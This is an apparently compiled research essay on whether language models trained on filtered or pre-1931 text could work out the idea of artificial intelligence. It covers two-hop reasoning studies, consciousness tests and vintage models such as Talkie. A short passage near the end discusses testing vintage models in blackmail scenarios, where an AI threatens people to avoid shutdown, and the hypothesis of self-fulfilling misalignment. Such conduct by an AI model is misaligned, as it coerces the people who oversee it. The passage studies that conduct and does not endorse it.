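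The four models in this experiment, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also answered many of the combined questions when they could first write out the steps, starting with whom Russ had married, but they did no better than guessing when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models, but neither helped. One was to force it to store the two facts in the right order in its layers, and the other was to reward it for finding Hay on the way to the answer.

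The same model could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate steps if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when one fact was invented and the other real. For example, after learning that an invented woman's favourite programming language was Scala, it was asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered about 20 per cent of the questions that required both facts. It knew nearly all the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it knew both facts.

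Balesni and colleagues were surprised that a real fact made such a difference. A later experiment offers a likely reason. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them in chains. The trained network could solve a new chain if the later fact had been the later step of another chain in training, but not if that fact had only appeared alone, however long the training went on.

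Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the order of the network's layers. In the example of Russ, the lower layers would work out that his spouse is Hay, and the upper layers would then have to look up where Hay was born. But when the network learns Hay's birthplace as a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output and don't learn to look it up.

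In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, the test facts about birthplaces had appeared only on their own in training. The fact about who created Scala is real, and writers may have used it in many kinds of sentences, so the upper layers could have learned during pretraining to combine it with other facts.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same pattern in ordinary sentences. They invented 100,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and a friend. Some people appeared in sentences that combined two facts, while the rest appeared only in plain biographies. They then trained the models to answer combined questions about some of the people in the first group. The table shows how the percentage of new combined questions that the smallest model answered correctly varied with the extra text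 in its training.

| Extra training text | People who appeared in combined sentences | People who never did |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts only, repeated as database entries | 1 | 1 |
| Sentences like "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in 1977" | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences like "Zinedine's closest friend was born in 1977" | 54 | 1 |
| Both kinds of sentence, also as database entries | 76 | 1 |

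Sentences that named the friend barely helped by themselves, although they contain more information. Karmim and colleagues think these sentences encourage a model to learn direct associations, while sentences that leave out the name force it to work out who the friend is. No mixture of text helped with people who had never appeared in a combined sentence, even though the models had learned up to 97 per cent of the individual facts about them.

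Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined text is necessary and that larger models wouldn't escape the limit, but their largest model, with 774 million weights, was too small to establish this. Llama 3 8B completed some chains about invented people who had never appeared in a combined sentence, so exposure isn't necessary for every fact in the chain. Zhang and colleagues overcame the limit by making the upper layers share their weights with the lower ones and passing everything through the network twice, so that whatever the network had learned to look up in the first pass was available in the second. This network solved every kind of chain they tested. Written reasoning probably works for a similar reason, because once the model has written "Hay", the name goes back in at the bottom of the network.

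This ability is harder to measure in the largest models because nobody outside the companies that make them knows what text they were trained on. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might guess the answer, the United States, just because her name often appears near it. The researchers therefore left out questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in the training text. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning was shrinking in larger models, but they warn that this may partly reflect memorised answers.

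### A missing piece of grammar

Most of these experiments add facts to a model, whereas a filter removes text before training. Linguists have used such filters to study how much grammar a learner can infer without direct examples. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and an adjective normally follows the number. They found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words, in about 0.02 per cent of the sentences. They removed them all and trained models from scratch on the rest.

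A model passed an item in the test if it preferred the correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Choosing at random would pass about 6 per cent of the items. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 per cent, and models that had never seen such a correct phrase still passed 47 per cent. The second group also gave poor scores to "a blue five pencils", which people dislike too. It has the right word order but the wrong sort of adjective. Simple models that counted strings of two or four words passed no items.

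Misra and Mahowald then removed related phrases as well, to find which text had made this possible. Removing the phrases that looked most similar, such as "the usual forty dollars", had very little effect. Phrases that treat an amount as a single thing, like "a few days" or "six months is a long time", mattered much more. Without them, the unseen phrase became 36.5 per cent less likely on average. Removing a larger amount of random text had a smaller effect, so the drop came from losing these phrases in particular. Something similar may be true of the idea of AI. The most useful adjacent text could then be quite different from the robot stories a person would think of first.

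Results for other constructions are mixed. Misra and Mahowald mention work by Patil and colleagues, who also trained models on filtered corpora and found evidence that the models generalise grammatical rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), named after the claim that children hear too few examples to learn grammar from them alone, found no consistent effect of removing direct examples. Removing them sometimes helped, possibly because the removed sentences were complicated. Some of the remaining sentences may have contained important cues, as the paper notes. Anyone trying to remove every statement of the idea of AI would face the same problem.

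These experiments come closest to testing reconstruction, because they filter the text before pretraining a model from scratch. They show that removing every known example of something doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning it. But "a beautiful five days" is a new arrangement of word types that occur in almost every paragraph, so a model gets much more practice with its parts than with computability and nerve cells. Misra and Mahowald also tested only whether the models accepted the phrase, not whether they could interpret it.

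### From known facts to a new concept

Some forms of the idea of AI would be familiar to a filtered model trained on stories about artificial beings and philosophy that outlines a reasoning machine. Such a model could then infer that machines of this sort now exist, even if no document said so. This would be similar to identifying a hidden city, and the results of Treutlein and colleagues are reasonable evidence that a large model could do it if its training data contained enough clues.

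The idea of a machine that learns language is different, because few of the remaining documents describe anything close to it. Still, the phrase "a machine that learned to talk from books" contains only familiar words, so a model could probably continue it sensibly if it appeared in a prompt. Producing that combination of words unprompted is harder, because so many other combinations are possible.

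Suppose a model knows a thousand kinds of thing, a thousand abilities and a thousand ways of gaining an ability. These make a billion combinations, nearly all of them pointless, such as a bridge that learned to sing from the tides. If all are equally likely at first, ten independent clues that each favour the right one by 2 to 1 still leave the odds at almost a million to one against it. Thirty such clues bring the odds to about even, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A modern web corpus could easily contain thirty, so a shortage of evidence may not be the main obstacle.

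But the clues would have to help distinguish an essay machine that learned from text from one whose rules programmers wrote by hand. Schools would go back to handwritten exams in either case. A report that novelists were suing a technology company for copying millions of books would be better evidence that the machine had learned from text. Bayes' rule also compares only hypotheses that somebody has already listed, so training would have to form the right combination of ideas before any clue could count in its favour. The experiments on hidden cities, coins and married couples did not test this step, because each ended in a city, a number or a name that the model already had.

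The two-hop experiments used facts about particular people and things, such as where Hay was born. The argument from computing and neuroscience instead joins general statements, for example that one machine can carry out any procedure and that nerve cells follow rules. If the pattern found by Zhang and colleagues also holds for general statements, these should be easier for a model to combine, because textbooks apply the claim about procedures to many different problems and a model has probably seen it as a later step in many arguments. However, this extrapolates from a network trained on meaningless symbols.

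### Would a more capable model rederive it?

A pessimist about filtering can point out that the failures mostly come from small models or from models that had to answer immediately. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at finding hidden values, and all four models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine separately learned facts when they wrote out their reasoning. A model that can write thousands of words before answering could work through the premises one by one. On this view, filtering only delays the result. The 2023 blog post contains a similar concession, that a very capable system could in principle derive what its developers had removed.

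The successes arguably look like interpolation, which means filling gaps between familiar examples. The models attached a new label to Paris, or accepted ordinary words in a new order. When Karmim and colleagues withheld every example of combining facts about a group of people, the models learned the individual facts but couldn't combine them. A concept that no document describes would be a much larger gap than any of these.

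The pessimist has the stronger argument about written reasoning, but only for a model that already has a question to reason about. Nobody asks a model questions during pretraining, and someone who later asks how a machine might learn to talk has already supplied a large part of the idea. Another practical obstacle is that models usually learn to reason at length in post-training, where they ordinarily also learn that they are AIs.

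When models answer immediately, the optimist's case is stronger, at least for models small enough for researchers to train in such experiments. Small models therefore seem unlikely to work out the idea of artificial intelligence during pretraining alone. Whether the largest models could do so is an open question, because their ability to find hidden values is not evidence that they can form a concept missing from their training data.

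A negative result from a small model would therefore mean very little. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a two-hop test in which the prompt supplied all the facts. It gave the birth years of three people, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those others was born. Even among models with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, only ordinary transformers did better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. They were right about half the time, and 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt removed most of that advantage. Llama 3 8B could connect some chains of facts given in the prompt, so training probably matters as well as size. But the filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained is slightly smaller than the models in the birth-year test and had about half as much training. If its base version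 showed no sign of working out the idea of AI, this might only mean that it couldn't reliably combine two facts.

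## How can a test tell a reconstructed idea from a leaked or prompted one?

Success would be as hard to interpret as failure, because a model trained on filtered text might have got the idea from text the filter missed or from the prompt. Philosophers who wanted to test machines for consciousness faced this problem earlier, so their proposals are a useful starting point.

### Keeping a machine ignorant of consciousness

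In 2017, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed the AI Consciousness Test in the Scientific American article *Is Anyone Home?*. They observe that nearly every adult quickly understands stories about people who swap bodies, survive death or leave their bodies. They think people understand these stories because they know from the inside what it is like to be conscious, and that a being with no experience at all would find them extremely hard to grasp, much as somebody deaf from birth couldn't appreciate a Bach concerto.

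A machine trained on human writing could talk about souls without being conscious, because people have written so much about them. Schneider and Turner would therefore keep the machine in a "box", with no internet access and no information about conscious experience or neuroscience. They would first ask whether it thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. Next they would see how it handles ideas such as body swaps and the afterlife, and then how it handles philosophical problems about consciousness. At the most demanding level, they would see whether it invents and uses concepts like these without human help. They regard passing as sufficient evidence of consciousness, but not necessary, since an infant would fail.

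Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described a similar experiment in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). For years' worth of training, the system would learn only about things like balls, castles and toys, and its teachers would never mention consciousness. Someone would then tell it that consciousness is poorly understood and explain how people describe it. Sutskever would take it seriously if the system replied that it had been feeling this all along but hadn't known how to express it. He thought the experiment would have to wait for systems that learn from much less data. The commentary *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness* welcomes the idea but adds that a conscious system could still fail the test.

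In Sutskever's test, the examiner explains consciousness before the system has to say anything about it, so only what the system adds can count as evidence. At the most demanding level of Schneider and Turner's test, the examiner explains nothing. To test whether a model can work out the idea of AI, the examiner has to explain almost nothing too. But the model would have to get the idea from text rather than from experience, so its corpus has to include plenty of text on related subjects.

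### Enough language to understand the question

One of Schneider's sample questions is "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" The question avoids words such as "soul" and "mind", but Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, point out that the machine must still know what survival and death are. It also needs a word like "sad" to answer as a conscious being might. It could then connect deletion with death and death with sadness, and reply that it would be sad, though none of these steps obviously requires experience.

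The examiner therefore needs a machine with the right amount of knowledge, which Udell and Schwitzgebel call the "epistemic sweet spot." In their example, the machine should be able to discuss a film about people who swap jobs but not one about people who swap bodies. Udell and Schwitzgebel assume, for the sake of argument, that the sweet spot exists.

A test may not be able to tell a reconstructed idea of AI from a prompted one, because a question like "If a machine had learned to write from old letters, what would it get wrong?" contains most of its own answer. A vaguer question reveals less, but it is also less clear what is being asked. It is easier to measure how much the question reveals than to remove the hint. The researcher can put the same question to a second model whose corpus also lacks the robot stories, the philosophy and the computing. If that model answers just as well, the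 answer probably came from the question.

Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the test has no suitable audience. People want such a test because they suspect that a machine could talk convincingly about consciousness without being conscious. A machine in a box has the same inner workings as one outside it, so these people should suspect its answers too. Anyone who already trusts what machines say about their experience doesn't need the test.

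This objection doesn't apply to the idea of AI, because reconstruction isn't a hidden experience. A model that reaches the idea by associating words, and then uses it correctly in new cases, has reconstructed it. The test should still include cases where the obvious association leads to a wrong answer, because of chains like the one from deletion to sadness.

### Attempts to run the consciousness test

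Nobody seems to have published results from a language model pretrained without text about consciousness, but at least two groups want to train one. *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal posted online in 2026, aims for a model with a trillion weights and puts the cost at 3 to 30 million dollars for computing, plus about another million for preparing the data. The proposal includes an independent tester who would try to get mentions of consciousness past the filter.

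In the comments, a researcher reports that he has trained models with about three billion weights and plans to reach eight billion. He had spent the previous month or so improving his filters so that he wouldn't announce a positive result and then have someone find documents about consciousness in the training data. Another commenter doubts that any filter would work. If the filter is thorough, the model won't understand the questions, and if it isn't, the answers will only reflect what the filter missed. A third points out that fiction is full of people who wonder, remember and deceive, so much of the structure of the concept of consciousness survives even when every explicit discussion of it is removed.

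In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) instead put about 50 questions to ordinary models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights, and checked the answers with classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Because these models were trained on ordinary text, the experiment can't show where their ideas about consciousness came from. The classifiers could still help check whether a filtered model represents an idea that doesn't appear in its answers.

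### Removing one layer at a time

A test for the idea of AI could use six models that differ only in their training text. The first is trained on everything, and the second on everything except text about AI. The third is also trained without stories and legends about artificial beings, the fourth also without philosophy of mind, the fifth also without neuroscience, and the sixth also without computing. Other permitted documents would replace the removed text, as in the study by Tice and colleagues.

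The order of removal affects the result. If philosophy of mind and computing are each enough to convey the idea of a reasoning machine, removing philosophy first would change nothing, and then removing computing would eliminate the idea. Computing would therefore appear to be its only source. Removing the same four subjects in the opposite order would expose this mistake and would need only three more models. Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 per run, so nine models would cost about $315,000. Training every combination of the four subjects, plus the unfiltered model, would cost about $595,000. Repeat runs would multiply either figure.

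Some documents, such as Turing's 1950 paper, belong to several layers. Removing individual tokens rather than whole documents would help with these. Rathi and Radford found that such filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the model gets enough pretraining. This is encouraging for weakening a model's knowledge of a whole subject, but less so for a test of reconstruction, where a few mislabelled passages could reveal the idea.

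The team would also need to know whether its models can piece together any idea at all. It could invent a device, describe each part in a separate document, and add those documents to every corpus. If no model can work out what the device does, the team can't conclude anything from the models' failure to work out AI.

### What to ask the models

Ordinary post-training would teach the model the idea of AI, so the simplest choice is to test a base model, but base models are hard to question. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions without teaching it modern ideas. They took the answers from documents printed before 1914 and rejected any answer containing a word that wasn't in its source passage, apart from a short list of function words. A team could do the same with a corpus that has no text about AI. It would still have to check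 the questions, because Luo and colleagues used a modern model to write their first thousand.

The most demanding probe is a story opening that could lead to the idea but doesn't name it, such as "The widow had no more letters from her husband, so the clockmaker took the four thousand he had already written and". In most continuations, the clockmaker will probably store or burn the letters. Raters who don't know which model wrote which text would count the continuations in which he builds something that learns to write like the husband. They would have to read closely, because rare hits are often accidents, as they were in Šekrst's test of Pythia.

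Surprisal is a more sensitive measure, because it can detect a preference that almost never appears in a model's writing. Luo and colleagues measure it in bits per byte:

bits per byte = (sum of −ln *p* over the tokens of the scored text) / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

In plain English text, a byte is one character. Suppose a prompt reads "The engine had learned spelling only from misprinted books, so when it wrote, it". The continuation "repeated the misprints." is 23 bytes, and "corrected the misprints." is 24. If their total surprisals are 16 and 20 nats (invented numbers), they average 1.0 and 1.2 bits per byte, so the model predicts the true continuation better.

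But the model might find "repeated" the more likely word regardless of the prompt. The team would therefore add a second prompt, in which a scholar had built the correct spelling of every word into an engine that copies misprinted books, so that "corrected" is the better continuation. A model passes only if its preference reverses. Both prompts more or less state the idea, so this probe measures how well a model understands the idea when it is supplied, not whether the model could have thought of it.

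A test that adds hints gradually would fall between the two methods. The team could start with the widow's letters and add one fact at a time, for instance that the clockmaker's engine can change its own settings, that it changes them after every wrong guess, and that it is guessing the next word of a letter. The score is the number of hints a model needs before half its continuations describe a machine that learns to write. Nearly any model should reach that threshold with all three hints, so the team should compare how many hints different models need. The team should also vary the order of the hints, in case one is enough by itself.

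### Subtracting the general damage

A model trained without any text about computing may do worse on these probes only because it is worse at reasoning or at following a story. The team needs a control concept to distinguish this from the loss of the idea. One commenter on the consciousness proposal recommends first filtering out an unrelated concept, such as love, to see how readily a model recovers it.

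Hot-air ballooning might be a suitable comparison idea in a test about AI. A filter can remove the literature on ballooning, and other text would still contain the facts needed to work out the idea, such as that hot air rises and that a light bag can hold it. Removing philosophy of mind from the corpus shouldn't make it harder for a model to think of a balloon. From the second model onwards, every corpus would lack explicit text about both AI and ballooning, and the team would write equally difficult probes for the two ideas.

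The measure for each removal is then

*D* = (*A* before − *A* after) − (*C* before − *C* after)

where *A* is the percentage of AI probes that the model passes, *C* is the percentage of balloon probes, and "before" and "after" refer to the removal. Statisticians call this a difference in differences. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Text removed so far | AI probes passed, *A* | Balloon probes passed, *C* | *D* for the latest removal |
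|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 88 | – |
| Explicit text about AI and ballooning | 52 | 50 | 0 |
| Also stories of artificial beings | 49 | 49 | 2 |
| Also philosophy of mind | 41 | 48 | 7 |
| Also neuroscience | 38 | 46 | 1 |
| Also computing | 22 | 41 | 11 |

For example, *D* for computing is (38 − 22) − (46 − 41), or 11 points. In this invented case, a model that has read nothing explicit about AI or ballooning recovers the two ideas about equally well, so AI is not special. Computing and philosophy of mind seem to have supplied most of the parts of the idea of AI, and robot stories very few.

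The subtraction assumes that general damage lowers both scores by the same number of points. This fails if one concept is much easier than the other, or if one score is already so low that it can hardly fall further, so several control concepts would be better than one. With 200 probes per concept, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. *D* combines four scores, so its standard error would be about 7 points if their errors were independent, and the 7 points for philosophy could easily be noise. Using 5,000 probes per concept would reduce the standard error of *D* to about 1.4 points, but it wouldn't remove the variation between training runs, which only repeat runs can measure.

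### Looking for leaks

A high *D* for philosophy of mind could mean that the model needed the philosophy to work out the idea, or that some of the philosophy stated the idea outright. The second is quite likely because philosophers often discuss thinking machines, so the team would have to search the adjacent layers especially carefully.

A word search would miss leaked passages that express the idea in other words. A better method is to take the model's best answers and search the corpus for the passages that most resemble them. Luo and colleagues used this method to trace two facts that their model shouldn't have known. Both came from later volumes of long-running series, which passed the filter because the catalogue dated each volume by the year its series began.

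The independent tester from the consciousness proposal would help estimate how much the search missed. Suppose the tester plants 1,000 documents about AI, and two survive the filter. If the original corpus had five billion tokens about AI, a miss rate of 0.2 per cent would leave about 10 million. The team could then train a copy of the filtered model with 100 million tokens of such text added. If the filtered model scores well below the unfiltered one, and the copy scores about the same as the filtered model, leaks of the estimated size are unlikely to explain the filtered model's performance. But the tester's documents may be easier to catch than the ones already in the corpus.

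To check whether later text had leaked into models with a cutoff date, Luo and colleagues assembled 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured the surprisal of each event's description, which should rise after the cutoff. The average can rise even if a few later events have leaked, so they also asked the models about individual events and had another language model mark the answers. A model's failure to answer questions about later events is evidence against a leak only if it can recall earlier ones. The better of their two question-answering models gave the right year and correct details for just 6.2 per cent of the events before its cutoff, so it could have read about many later events and still failed the questions.

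Arbitrary facts about AI can help reveal leaks in a model filtered by subject, which has no cutoff date to test against. A model could conceivably work out the idea of a machine that learns language, but not the name "ChatGPT" or the year of its release. If a filtered model prefers the real name to equally plausible invented ones, it has probably read some text about AI. The team would also have to ask about equally obscure names from permitted subjects, to check that the model can remember such names. Even if the model shows no preference for the real name, it might still have read a leaked document without names or dates.

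### Telling an ordinary model to forget

Experiments with cutoff dates suggest that telling an existing model to answer as if it had never heard of AI doesn't work, though it would be far cheaper. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told three models to ignore everything after a certain date. The models succeeded between 65 and 81 per cent of the time on direct questions about later events. They chose the right answer between 39 and 62 per cent of the time on questions where later events mattered only indirectly, such as how busy airports will be in 2020 for a model with a 2018 cutoff.

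Asking the models to think step by step often lowered their success rates. GPT-4o's rate on the indirect questions fell from about 50 to 25 per cent, perhaps because the reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff. Asai and colleagues got better results when they had the model first restate its cutoff and then briefly recall relevant facts with their dates. Even with their best prompts, the models failed on more than a quarter of the indirect questions.

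A concept should be harder to suppress than an event, because it affects how a model understands many other things. An instruction to ignore AI also has to name or describe it, and the model has to use its knowledge of AI to decide what to leave out. At best, such a test would show how well a model can imitate ignorance.

### What a team would have to report

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, set out four requirements for experiments in which people talk to a model trained only on text from before a certain date. They apply equally well to a corpus with a missing subject:

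| Requirement | How a test of the idea of AI could fail it | What the team should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding: what the corpus represents | Readers think the model has never met the idea, when it has only lost the documents that one filter caught | The sources, the filter and a list of the removed documents |
| Integrity: whether the boundary holds in the complete system | The idea enters through post-training, a prompt or a search tool | Every component, with leak checks on the system that the team actually tested |
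| Specification: what the team fixed in advance | The team rewrites its prompts until the filtered model looks clever | The prompts, hints and scoring rules, with all the answers |
| Attribution: what the comparison holds constant | The filtered model is simply worse at writing | The differences between the models, the control scores and any repeat runs |

Yakura and colleagues couldn't fully meet the last requirement, because they compared a model trained on text from before 1930 with a much larger modern one. They note that no available model differs from the pre-1930 model only in its training cutoff. Models trained side by side on layered corpora would come much closer to meeting the requirement.

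They also suggest training two copies of the 1930 model on later text, one with the Second World War and one without it. They expect that somebody would have to write the second corpus, because nearly all the text of the period refers to the war. Removing AI from recent web text may be difficult for the same reason, but a researcher can avoid much of that difficulty by using only text from before the field existed.

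## What do models trained only on old text make of thinking machines?

Several groups have trained language models only on old text, mostly to study history, forecasting or invention. The researcher Owain Evans calls these vintage language models. None of the groups set out to test whether a model can work out the idea of AI, but a model trained on text from before 1931 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on that question. Nobody had to recognise and remove text about AI, because neither the field nor electronic computers existed yet.

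### What a cutoff date removes

Text published before 1931 describes many artificial beings, including Čapek's robots. It also contains parts of the idea of a reasoning machine, such as descriptions of Babbage's engines and Lovelace's notes. In 1870, the economist William Stanley Jevons presented a "logical piano" to the Royal Society. Its user typed premises on a keyboard, and the machine eliminated every combination of terms that contradicted them.

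But the cutoff date also removes Turing's universal machine (1936), McCulloch and Pitts's logical nerve cells (1943), Shannon's letter prediction (1948) and Hebb's account of learning (1949). A filtered modern corpus would keep these, along with a vast number of pages about ordinary computers. So a vintage corpus contains less about AI and also fewer of the concepts needed to work out the idea.

If a vintage model writes well about an artificial servant, it has probably learned from stories about such servants. A description of a machine that learned to write from a library would be far more impressive, because the model would have reached the idea without most of the argument from computing and neuroscience. Failure would be only weak evidence that a filtered modern model would fail too, because the modern model has more relevant text to learn from.

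A modern corpus also benefits from hindsight, because people who know about computers have searched older writing for passages that now look prophetic and quoted them many times. One user found that the vintage model Talkie sometimes mentioned Babbage but couldn't identify Ada Lovelace. A modern corpus without any text about AI could easily contain more about her than the text of her own century does.

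### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie, the largest vintage model its developers know of, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works up to then. Training Talkie took roughly as much computing as training the filtered model of Tice and colleagues, as estimated by multiplying weights by tokens.

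The team also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computing as Talkie, on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web pages. Talkie did about as well as this model on basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Levine and colleagues tested how well Talkie anticipated the future by measuring its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times. Average surprisal rose for events after the cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise may come from vocabulary. A report of a satellite launch contains words that were rare in 1930, which raise surprisal even if a reader then could have expected somebody to reach space. The published averages cover whole decades, so they don't show whether the arrival of computers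 was more or less surprising than other events.

The team also tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. They gave short Python exercises to vintage models of several sizes and to their modern counterparts. The prompt included some solved exercises as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every new one. The vintage models solved far fewer exercises than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all either one simple line or a small change to an example.

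In one exercise, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that Talkie understands inverse functions. It might also be luck, since a model that copies a function 100 times with small variations will sometimes change the right symbol. Either way, the idea of a program came from the prompt.

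Talkie's training data also includes some text from after 1930. When someone asked an early version who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The final version also gives some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "giant brains". If documents about the United Nations got past the team's filter, articles about giant brains may have too, and a good answer about thinking machines could have come from one of them.

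The team planned to follow Talkie with a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and hoped to release it in summer 2026. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early October. In mid-September, Levine and colleagues' page still described it as a plan, and that month Yakura and colleagues called the existing Talkie one of the largest historical models.

### Conversations about computers

Anyone can talk to the chat version of Talkie, and users have posted some of its answers about computers. These users chose which answers to post, usually asked each question once, and had no second model for comparison.

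In 1930, a computer was a person who did sums, and "digital" could refer to fingers. When a user asked about the future of computers, Talkie's reply was that they might work in offices, from about ten to six, for a comfortable wage. When the user asked about *digital* computers, the reply was that they calculate with their fingers, unlike computers who use machines, which is a reasonable answer for 1930. Another user asked for advice on programming a computer and got instructions for levelling an instrument and lining up its scales of inches and feet.

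These answers show what the words meant in Talkie's corpus, but not whether Talkie has the idea of a calculating machine, which it might have under another name.

Another question avoided the problem by asking whether electrical machines might one day do the calculations that human computers did by hand. Talkie answered that this was not impossible but very unlikely. The main reason it gave was the "personal equation", a term astronomers used for consistent differences between observers. It also claimed that people would always have to check the results, because proving a calculation correct is something "machinery can no more do" than think.

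That answer was out of date even for 1930. The US census had used Herman Hollerith's electrical machines to count punched cards in 1890, and many offices had adding machines by 1930. So the answer reflects the model's poor use of its corpus as well as what people knew at the time.

The comparison with thinking is more informative because it treats a thinking machine as an obvious example of something impossible, which only works if the idea is already familiar. A model trained to predict text tends to reproduce common opinions, and a writer in 1930 would often have mentioned a thinking machine only to dismiss it. Asking a model whether such machines are possible therefore mostly measures the opinions common in its training text. Talkie might show more of the idea if it had to continue a story in which such a machine already existed.

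Talkie also ruled out other changes that later happened. In a reply to one user, it predicted that India would certainly never be free of British rule. *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its prediction that sound films will never replace silent ones. Its answers aren't always sceptical, since it also predicted that people would use flying machines for everyday transport. Still, its sceptical answers about calculating machines may have little to do with machines in particular.

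The user who had asked about electrical calculation then described a possible design, mentioning Leibniz's way of writing every number with 0 and 1, Boole's algebra of two values, and relays, which are electrical switches that can operate one another. The user asked whether an array of relays could calculate quickly and accurately. Talkie replied that it could in theory, but that the cost would be enormous and nobody would be found to operate it.

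The user's question had already more or less explained the main idea, that relay circuits can carry out Boole's algebra, which Shannon showed in his 1937 master's thesis. Talkie only had to agree, and all it added was objections. To find out whether it agreed for good reasons, the user could have described a machine that sounded just as learned but couldn't possibly work.

Talkie might well have accepted that machine too. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, asked it for a picture of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a modern image format. It replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and that pelicans are sometimes seen fishing on horseback. A model that answers this fluently about a term it doesn't know can also sound as if it understands a machine when it doesn't.

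### Does Talkie describe itself as a machine?

In *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, the model describes itself as an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856, who studied law but never practised it. The question invited a human answer, so this is weak evidence about how the model would otherwise describe itself. Modern models can also answer as if they were human. In Šekrst's diary test, OLMo 2 nearly always described a human day, although its training text contained plenty about chatbots.

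Talkie has no system prompt, the standing instructions developers often use to tell a model what it is. Landymore quotes David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's developers, as saying that models like it aren't yet smart enough to work out their own cutoff date by introspection. According to Highload's Ukrainian article *Вінтажний чат-бот*, Duvenaud wants to use Talkie to study how language models form a concept of themselves, since it doesn't know what a language model is. Nobody seems to have published such a study yet, or a systematic test of what any vintage model makes of robots or thinking machines.

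Vintage models could also help test the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis. One user wondered how Talkie would behave in Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, since its training data shouldn't include later stories about computers that turn on people. Another replied that the data could include *R.U.R.*, and that old text also contains much about slaves who resist their masters. Removing modern text makes such passages a larger share of the corpus, and post-training then teaches the model to obey requests as a servant would.

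The first user answered that Talkie wouldn't call itself a slave, whereas a modern assistant will say that it is an AI. This difference matters if models copy the characters they identify with. Talkie described itself as a man born in 1856, which fits the first user's view, but one answer to a leading question can't prove it. It would also be hard to run the blackmail test on Talkie without first explaining computers, electronic messages and what it means to shut a model down, which would give it much of the idea of AI.

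### A computer with a diseased lung

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) describe TimeCapsule, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained on text published between 1800 and 1875. They prompted it with words whose modern meanings it couldn't have learned. For "internet", it produced a phrase about the sea, and for "airplane", a muddled passage that ends with an air pump. For "computer", it described a right lung that was "enlarged and hypertrophied" and full of pus.

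Grigorian and Yaghoobian see this as an attempt to make sense of an impossible concept with Victorian ideas. They suggest a chain of associations from "computer" to calculation, then to statistics, to the statistics of births and deaths, and finally to diseased lungs. They point out that writing about computation at the time often concerned life insurance and mortality.

It seems more likely that the model just drifted off topic. Nothing in the completion states that the computer *is* a lung, and it reads like a line from a post-mortem report. Medical texts made up about 7 per cent of the corpus's documents, so a weak model could easily start imitating one. Grigorian and Yaghoobian print only one completion for each word and don't measure any of the steps in their proposed route. If familiar words such as "almanac" and invented words such as "brompeter" led to completions about diseased organs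 just as often, the apparent connection with calculation would disappear.

The model can still imitate the style of its period. One of two literary scholars thought humans had written four of its ten passages, including a rambling one about a country parish whose dullness he took as a sign of authenticity. Both scholars also mistook many genuine Victorian passages for machine-generated text. Old-fashioned prose is therefore poor evidence that a model has combined ideas as a Victorian would have.

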